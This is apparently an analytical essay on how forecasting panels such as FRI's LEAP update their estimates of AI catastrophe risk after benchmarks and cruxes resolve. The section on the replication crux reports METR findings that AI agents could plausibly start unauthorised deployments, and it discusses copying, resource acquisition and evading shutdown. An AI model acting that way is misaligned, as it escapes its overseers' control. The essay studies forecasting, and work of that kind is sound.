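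Three months after the first survey, FRI told the 77 forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Sixty-five replied, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, nine raised them, and 30 left them unchanged. If the 35 who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this lopsided would occur about six times in a thousand, so the downward shift is probably real.

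It is less clear whether the trial caused the shift. FRI also showed the forecasters one another's answers, and those who saw they were far above the median may have lowered their forecasts for that reason. The spread of forecasts did narrow sharply in the second survey. To separate the two effects, FRI would have had to show a random half of the forecasters only the trial results, or only their colleagues' forecasts.

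The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question suggest that they lowered their forecasts less than they should have. FRI asked them to suppose that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models and that 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, then to give the outbreak risk for several success rates in the other group. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. In the original trial, the panel had expected a success rate of about 27%, and the actual rate was about 5%. If the same relationship held for 2025, the typical forecast should have fallen by a little more than half, but it fell by a third. This comparison is rough because it combines medians that belong to different people and uses answers about one trial to judge reactions to another.

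The published summary gives only medians and counts of how many people's estimates rose or fell, but FRI can probably do better with the data it has. It set out to record in advance how each person's view of the risk would depend on the trial's result. If those answers are complete, FRI could plot expected against realized updates for 65 matched respondents. Under the assumptions used earlier for that test, that is about twice the number needed to distinguish a panel that moves as predicted from one that doesn't move.

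Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately. Six lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, eight did not change them and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The least surprised people thus changed their estimates in much the same way as everyone else, which is odd if surprise drove the change. With only 15 people, this could easily be chance, and some of them had still overestimated how much the models would help.

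A repeat of the trial would make a very good crux, because the answer is a number and the conditional forecasts already exist. If 15% of novices with language models succeeded in a repeat, halfway between two of the rates the panel had been asked to suppose, the panel's typical forecast should be about 0.46%. The forecasters thought such a result unlikely. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% in 2026 and 11% by 2030. But forecasters have badly underestimated AI on other tests, so it would be worth checking.

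### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's members had a similar surprise in 2026, on questions that FRI had asked them months before. In LEAP's second wave, which closed in September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2027. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

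The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2040 had ranged from 30% to 81%, and a tenth of the experts gave 10% or less. According to LEAP's analysis of their written explanations, optimists often cited a remark in January 2025 by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids. The optimists were right about the pace, although the November proof concerned a different problem. Pessimists argued that current AI can apply known techniques but can't invent the new concepts such a proof would need, and several expected that it would take an entirely new kind of system.

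Other panelists had low numbers for a much duller reason. Under the rules of the prize, at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, and in the only case so far the gap was more than seven years. They concluded that 2027 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. The date on which the question resolves therefore depends on what it requires:

| Requirement | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
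|---|---|---|---|
| A panel of mathematicians promptly accepts the AI's part in the proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The prize, awarded after two years | No | Yes | Yes |
| The prize, awarded after seven years | No | No | Yes |

FRI has arranged for five mathematicians to judge the AI's contribution, which suggests that the top row applies. The mathematicians would still have to agree that the proof probably wouldn't have been possible without AI. Some pessimists stressed this condition in their explanations, while most optimists read it more loosely.

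FRI asked about the risk of catastrophe in May and June 2026, five months before the proof, and has published no later round. It also published no forecasts of that risk if a Millennium Prize Problem were solved. So even if it asks about the risk again in early 2027, nobody will be able to compare any change with a prediction.

Because panelists wrote down their reasons, FRI could still sort them into those who thought current AI could not do such mathematics, those who only expected the prize committee to be slow, and those who expected an early solution. The proof contradicts the first group and gives the others much less new information, so if it changed anyone's view of the danger, it should have changed the first group's view the most. Sorting by forecast alone wouldn't work, since a panelist who wrote 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule had no reason to be surprised by the proof.

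The likely change in a doubter's risk estimate is modest. Suppose she raises her probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 from 10% to 30%. In Wave 9, the median conditional forecasts of the risk by 2100 were about 3.5% if progress is not rapid and 10% if it is. With those figures, her risk estimate should rise from about 4.2% to 5.5%. To detect a change that size reliably, FRI would need roughly 95 doubters who answered both times, more than a third of the 264 people it could match between Wave 1 and Wave 8.

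### Tests of coding and forecasting

In Wave 4, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI.

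GPT-5.2's 33% score is less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader pointed out in a comment, there were only fifteen hard problems, so the model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. On a test this small, the record depends heavily on luck, and it can only go up because a worse score by a later model doesn't lower it. Still, five years of expected progress in a few weeks is hard to attribute to luck alone. FRI published no forecasts of risk conditional on this result either.

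ForecastBench, FRI's own test of how well AI forecasts, is more interesting for a panel that includes superforecasters, because it compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. In Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecasters. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

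One half of the benchmark consists of questions generated from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking things up quickly is a large advantage. AI systems had matched superforecasters on these in May. The other half consists of questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on those too, which no AI system had done before.

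"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least this large would be common if the two were equally accurate. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real shortfall is somewhat more plausible. FRI judged that the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead. Parity doesn't clearly answer the LEAP question, which asked panelists when AI would *beat* superforecasters. FRI also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so comparing them with today's AI systems requires a statistical adjustment for the different questions each side answered. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

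Superforecasters on the panel had expected most of this. FRI's blog post on Wave 5 described them as the most bullish group about automated forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the post left out a passage in the full report about how much forecasters disagreed over what the milestone would mean. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also said that an AI win wouldn't mean much. They thought the questions favoured machines with good access to data, and they distrusted a human baseline fixed in 2024.

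They also worried that, because FRI tests many systems every two weeks, one may eventually beat the superforecasters by chance. If ten systems are each slightly worse than the superforecasters and each has a 10% chance of beating them through luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This objection has weakened somewhat since February, when the superforecasters were still well ahead on the questions from prediction platforms, with a score of 0.40 against 0.59 for the nearest AI system (lower is better). By July several independent teams had caught up, and 17 submissions stood above the superforecasters on a preliminary table for the data questions, more than luck would usually produce.

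Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the standing of human forecasters, but its complaint about the summary is fair, and it matters for measuring updates. The superforecasters' written doubts are the closest thing on record to an expected update for this question. They were writing about forecasting skill, not danger, but someone who thinks parity on ForecastBench would prove little about AI has no obvious reason to worry more when it arrives. If their risk estimates turn out not to have moved, that will match what they told FRI to expect. A reader who knew only that they were "bullish" would think they had seen their own prediction come true early and not reacted.

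As with the Millennium Prize question, FRI had no forecasts of catastrophe conditional on this result, and it has published no risk estimates from the panel since. It could easily and partly fill this gap in the fall round of superforecasts, when participants will be thinking about how they compare with AI, by asking each of them for a risk estimate before it reveals the scores and another afterwards.

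### Has the replication crux resolved?

Unlike in the other cases, the participants' conditional forecasts are on record for the best convergent crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration. As Rosenberg and colleagues worded it, the crux is whether METR or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. METR published its first broad assessment of the leading companies' AI agents in May 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), agents inside those companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of AI, but could not have made them robust against a company's determined attempt to shut them down.

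| What a yes requires | How METR's conclusion compares |
|---|---|
| AI can devise effective strategies for copying itself | Close, since running without permission is a similar ability, though METR calls it only plausible |
| AI can acquire the resources it needs | Unclear, since a small deployment inside a company might use the company's own computers |
| AI can evade deactivation "in the wild" | Not met, at least against a company that is trying hard |
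| Testers conclude that AI has all three abilities | Not met |

The crux remains open. It can resolve yes only if all three abilities are present, and METR concluded against the third. It can't resolve no until the deadline passes.

The answer shouldn't count as a yes, because the question depends on what a testing organisation concludes, and METR didn't conclude that agents could survive in the wild. There is still an argument for a yes. The deactivation criterion concerns AI operating outside a controlled environment, and a company hunting for rogue agents on its own machines has advantages that nobody would have over copies scattered across rented computers. On the easier of the two readings of "avoiding shutdown", where one copy starts another when its provider cuts it off, the agents of early 2026 may also have been closer to passing than METR's sentence suggests. But a yes based on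 what METR might have found elsewhere would loosen the criteria after the fact.

The question may not stay open for long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that sturdier deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months, and METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. AI models have improved much since the spring. FRI should decide now which reading of "avoiding shutdown" applies, before a new assessment makes it obvious whom the ruling would favor.

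It should also go back to the 22 participants, as it has published no new risk forecasts from them since 2023. Their conditional forecasts are more than three years old, and some of them would probably give very different ones today. James, the skeptic who said he wouldn't be impressed if the abilities were present "only barely", could fairly say that he had in mind small deployments that a company can shut down.

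FRI can test the others before the crux resolves. In 2023 the median skeptic gave a yes a 1% chance and expected it to raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If a skeptic with those answers now thinks a yes is 30% likely, their risk estimate should already be about 0.36% by the averaging rule, more than three times what it was. A change that large would show up even among eleven people. If skeptics now consider a yes much more likely but still put the risk at 0.1%, either they no longer believe their conditional forecasts or they never connected the chance of a yes to their risk estimate. FRI could ask them which.

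Each person needs to give three numbers: the chance of a yes, the risk as they see it today, and the risk if the answer is yes. At LEAP's rates, the survey would cost about $500 for all 22. It would also give FRI an up-to-date baseline for when the crux resolves. Otherwise, FRI would have to compare an answer from 2027 or 2030 with what people thought a few weeks after GPT-4 came out.

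## Why an answered question may leave risk estimates unchanged

Skeptics who still put the risk at 0.1% after a worrying answer may be ignoring the evidence, or they may never have expected it to change their estimate much. They may think that very capable AI would be harmless, or have found something else reassuring. They may also now read the question differently, or be waiting to hear from people they trust. Panel data can help tell these explanations apart if the organisers asked the right questions beforehand.

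### The update was rightly small

Forecasters place most of the risk long after the cruxes resolve. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so more than nine tenths of the risk falls after 2050. The median expert's figures were 1.1% and 3%. Someone who worries about the AI systems of 2070 can reasonably keep the same estimate after seeing test results for the systems of 2029.

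A panelist might put the risk at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If a crux resolves reassuringly, and she halves the risk before 2050 but leaves the later risk unchanged, her forecast for 2100 falls from 5% to 4%. If a whole panel did this, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, organisers would need about 144 matched respondents to detect the fall reliably.

The fall from 2% to 1% in the 2050 forecast is three times as large in log odds, and about 16 people would be enough to detect it. LEAP already asks about 2030, 2050 and 2100, so FRI can make this comparison without adding a question. If neither forecast moves, the long horizon probably isn't the reason risk estimates stay unchanged.

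A low starting forecast is a weaker explanation for an unchanged estimate than it seems. The averaging rule limits how likely a large rise is, but an unlikely answer can still cause one. A skeptic at 0.1% who gave a yes a 1% chance could rise to as much as 10% after a yes without being inconsistent. The biology experts at 0.3% expected a single test result to multiply their estimate by five.

Organisers should check panellists' conditional forecasts before concluding that a small update was justified. If it was, most panellists will have forecast a change close to zero, and the few who expected to change their estimates a lot will have done so.

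### People disagree about what capable AI would do

A panel could agree that AI is advancing quickly and still disagree about the danger. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found a similar split over the economy. They were testing the economist Tom Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that forecasters mostly share the same economic logic and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive.

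Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's. They also forecast economic growth and other outcomes, giving a range for each, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's range, pooled the curves and split the total variance into four parts. They dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because those answers implied an impossible forecast for the slower scenarios.

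| Source of variation among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

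The 0.3% is small partly because the economists didn't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. Their median growth forecast was 3.3% if progress is rapid, and their forecasts for the other two scenarios combine to about 2.3%. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. With a one-point difference in growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes a forecast by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. If the economists had believed that rapid AI progress would bring growth of 30% a year, as some writers have suggested, the same gap in probability would have changed a forecast by nearly four points, and Cunningham might have been right.

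Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may picture different AI systems when they read "rapid". Some apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about AI. They think this effect is limited, because the respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

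The percentages don't apply to catastrophe. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a forecast of probability p has variance p(1 − p), and nearly all of the variance counts as uncertainty within each person rather than disagreement between people. If we pool the two camps of 2023, at 0.12% and 20%, in equal numbers, their disagreement makes up only 11% of the variance, although one estimate is about 170 times the other.

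If everybody accepted the median expert's Wave 9 forecasts for 2100, which were 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, someone certain of slow progress and someone certain of rapid progress would differ only fivefold. Disagreement about the next few years therefore can't explain the 170-fold gap between the two camps. The camps may still disagree about timing over a longer period, since they gave fairly similar chances of disaster over the next thousand years, but a crux that resolves by 2030 can't settle that either.

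The written reasons from Wave 9 also suggest that risk estimates depend heavily on views of what AI does in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out what share of all catastrophic risk each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those with low shares considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Knowing how fast AI is improving wouldn't settle that disagreement.

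LEAP's experts disagree more in their technology forecasts than the economists do in their growth forecasts. Across the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within each expert and 51% to differences between experts. The economists had decades of fairly steady growth to go on, while LEAP's questions cover things with almost no track record. For example, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up more than half of sales of new drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. Catastrophe has no track record at all, so experts probably disagree about it at least as much. But the LEAP figure doesn't separate disagreement about pace from disagreement about effects.

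Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see future AI as a controllable tool, think people can always switch it off and consider the risks overstated. Those in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. This fits the idea that people differ over what capable AI would be like. However, agreement with "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" was strongly correlated with the other beliefs, so the clusters don't separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about what it would do. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

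Two invented panelists, Lena and Omar, show how experts can agree on the answer to a question and still disagree about the risk. Lena gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and puts the risk at 2% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 1.1%. Omar gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, but puts the risk at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so his overall forecast is 12%. Progress turns out to be rapid, and both update exactly as they said they would. They now agree about the pace of AI, but Lena puts the risk at 2% and Omar puts it at 30%.

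### Other news pulled the other way

If a crux resolves in a worrying way and a government passes a strict AI law a month later, a panelist who reacts sensibly to both may end up with the same risk estimate as before. This is plausible, since three of the concerned participants in 2023 became less worried because of how politicians and the public were reacting to AI.

Panelists can even draw opposing conclusions from the same event. Before Wave 9, Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists who expected near-term government restrictions on AI releases took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected restrictions later argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action.

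People who give a conditional forecast should already have allowed for the likely policy response. Suppose a panelist puts the risk at 5% and says she would raise it to 10% if progress is rapid. The 10% averages two cases she thinks equally likely, 6% with strict rules and 14% without them. If rapid progress and strict rules both arrive, she should move to 6%. That is only about a quarter of the move she forecast, measured in log odds, though she has made no mistake. Policy news justifies such a shortfall only to the extent that she hadn't expected it.

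Regressing panelists' actual updates on their expected updates can reveal news of this kind. For example, three panelists might expect the answer to a crux to raise their estimates by 0, 0.5 and 1 in log odds, but a new law lowers everyone's estimate by 0.5. Their actual changes are then −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The average change is zero, as if nobody had reacted, but the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.5. The method is less helpful if the law mostly reassures the same people whom the crux alarmed, because the slope then falls too.

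FRI could check whether policy is the reason by asking again, in the same wave as the risk question, when a government will restrict a release. If it is, the panelists who now expect restrictions soonest should be the ones whose risk estimates fell furthest short of their predicted rise.

### The answer meant something else afterwards

People are good at explaining why an event that went against them doesn't count. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has co-written many of FRI's studies, catalogued the ways in which experts do this in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, lists three of them in its summary of the book:

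- *Off on timing.* A skeptic who said that AI couldn't do original mathematics by 2040 decides after a proof in 2026 that he had only the date wrong, and that AI will stall at the next barrier instead.
- *Close call*, or "almost right". A panelist who predicted an AI disaster by 2030 says that one nearly happened and that an alert engineer prevented it.
- *Bad luck.* A panelist who gave an event a 5% chance points out that things with a 5% chance do happen.

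In related work from 1998, Tetlock found that when a near miss threatened people's theories, they most often conceded the near miss but insisted that it wouldn't have mattered. A skeptic might grant that an AI agent almost shut down a power grid, but say that the operators would have restored it within hours. Experts whose predictions had failed mostly kept their confidence if they relied heavily on defences like this, and lowered it if they didn't. The defences may have helped experts keep their beliefs, or experts who would have kept their beliefs anyway may have used the defences to justify doing so.

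Any of these defences can be correct. Tetlock's benchmark for judging them is Bayesian updating, which requires people to say in advance how likely an outcome is on their own view and on the rival one. Take a skeptic who is 90% sure that AI will remain a controllable tool. If he is right, he thinks there is a 5% chance that testers will find by 2030 that AI can evade shutdown. If he is wrong, the chance is 40%. After a yes, his confidence should fall to

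0.90 × 5% / (0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 40%) = 53%

He can still say he was unlucky, but the outcome was eight times as likely if he was wrong as if he was right. If he puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% on the tool view and 1% on the other view, his estimate should rise from about 0.11% to 0.48%.

Written reasons help because they show whether a panelist objected to a test before or after seeing its result. An objection raised only afterwards may be an excuse. James, the 2023 skeptic, and the superforecasters who doubted ForecastBench recorded their objections early, so they can reasonably leave their estimates unchanged. Someone who expected the result to change their view, and found fault with the test only once the result was in, has less justification for doing so.

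Before a crux resolves, organisers can ask every panelist what would make them discount a yes. Afterwards, they can ask for the reasons behind each panelist's new forecast. Someone who doesn't know how the forecasts changed can then count the reasons that appear only in the later answer. If these reasons are mostly excuses, they should be common among panelists the answer went against and rare among the rest, who could complain about a badly designed test just as easily.

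### Everyone was waiting for someone else

In 2023 each camp's best crux for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubted that this reflected deference, but deferring to peers can be sensible. An economist who knows little about machine learning should probably give more weight to alignment researchers' conclusions from a METR report than to her own reading of it.

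Deference to the panel's last published median can slow the whole panel's response. Suppose a crux gives every member of a panel at 5% a good reason to move to 10%, but each member gives that median four times as much weight as their own judgment. In the first wave after the crux resolves, they answer about 5.8%. FRI publishes that, and they answer 6.4% in the next wave and 7.0% in the one after. The panel is moving toward 10%, but anyone who looked only at the first wave would conclude that it had hardly reacted.

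An organiser would therefore expect the shortfall to shrink over later waves even without further news. Panelists' distance from the last published median should also predict their movements better than their own conditional forecasts do. Regression to the mean can produce the same movement, so an experiment would be a cleaner test. FRI could show the panel's latest median to a random half of its members just before they answer the risk question. If the two halves answer alike, the published figures aren't holding anyone back, though panelists may still follow colleagues they talk to at work.

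### What moves people when no question has resolved

Some people change their risk estimates a lot during an hour of conversation, without any new events in the world. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

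About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and 89 people's answers could be matched across the two surveys. The main question was AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

The average, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The median jumped from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look much larger than it was. People who already knew the subject moved much less:

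| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. The expert row is based on two people who changed their answers, so it is weak evidence about experts. The trend across the other rows is stronger evidence, and the groups had started with similar estimates.

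The design has weak points. It lacked a comparison group, such as the audience of a talk on another subject. People who had just listened to a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known "a little" before. They also did not survey the audience again a month later.

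For a panel of experts, the lower rows are probably the better guide. Most of LEAP's experts have heard the main arguments, and so had the 2023 participants, whose views barely changed after eight weeks of discussion. A panel that includes the public or newcomers to AI should expect the opposite problem, because the articles, podcasts and talks that follow a resolved crux may change the views of people new to the arguments more than the answer does. Organisers could compare the two groups if they asked panelists, before the crux resolves, how familiar they are with the arguments.

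Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations are even less like newcomers, because they have usually published on the question in dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of 87 people from 18 projects. The 29 who replied had worked on 13 of those projects. Roughly ten said that beliefs had shifted, seven said that they hadn't, and twelve gave a complicated answer.

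Many who gave complicated answers said they had learned when each theory holds. One scholar said the studies showed "when my collaborator's intuition holds and when mine (and my prior findings) hold". Some who reported no change said the results had been inconclusive. An arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone entirely change their mind, and added that the results so far hadn't warranted it, which would make the small updates appropriate.

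A less flattering reading is that respondents defended their views against the evidence. Five scholars complained that their opponent hadn't moved enough, and nobody said that the results favoured the opponent. If 29 people had judged evenly balanced evidence fairly, at least a few should have thought that they had lost. Tetlock's defences would explain the pattern, but it would also appear if the losers hadn't replied. All the respondents had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and they described their own changes of mind from memory. Since nobody recorded their beliefs beforehand, the survey can't show which reading is right.

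### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Pattern in panel data | What organisers need on record |
|---|---|---|
| The update was rightly small | Most people expected to move little, and forecasts for 2050 move more than those for 2100 | Conditional forecasts, and risk forecasts for several dates |
| People disagree about what capable AI would do | Panelists come to agree about the pace of AI while their risk estimates stay far apart | Each person's scenario probabilities, and their risk forecast for each scenario |
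| Other news pulled the other way | People who expected larger rises still rise more than the rest, but nearly everyone ends lower than predicted | Policy forecasts from the same waves |
| People reinterpreted the answer | New reasons for discounting it appear afterwards, mostly among those it went against | Written reasons from before the answer |
| People followed their peers | The shortfall shrinks in later waves, and answers drift toward the last published median | Which results each person had seen, and when |

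Without conditional forecasts, the present data aren't enough to tell whether panelists were right to change their risk estimates only slightly or whether they reinterpreted the answer, for the questions on the Riemann hypothesis, the coding test and ForecastBench. The panelists' written reasons could help distinguish these explanations for some of these questions.

Opposing news and reinterpretation are just as hard to tell apart for the virology test. A forecaster who stays at 0.3% and cites tighter safeguards may be reporting a real change or may have found a convenient excuse.

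In LEAP, the effects of outside news and peer influence are also hard to separate, because FRI publishes the panel's answers in the same months that AI and AI policy change. The published medians don't distinguish a justifiably small update from a different view of what AI would do, either. For questions about pace, FRI could tell these two apart using the individual answers it holds from Waves 8 and 9.
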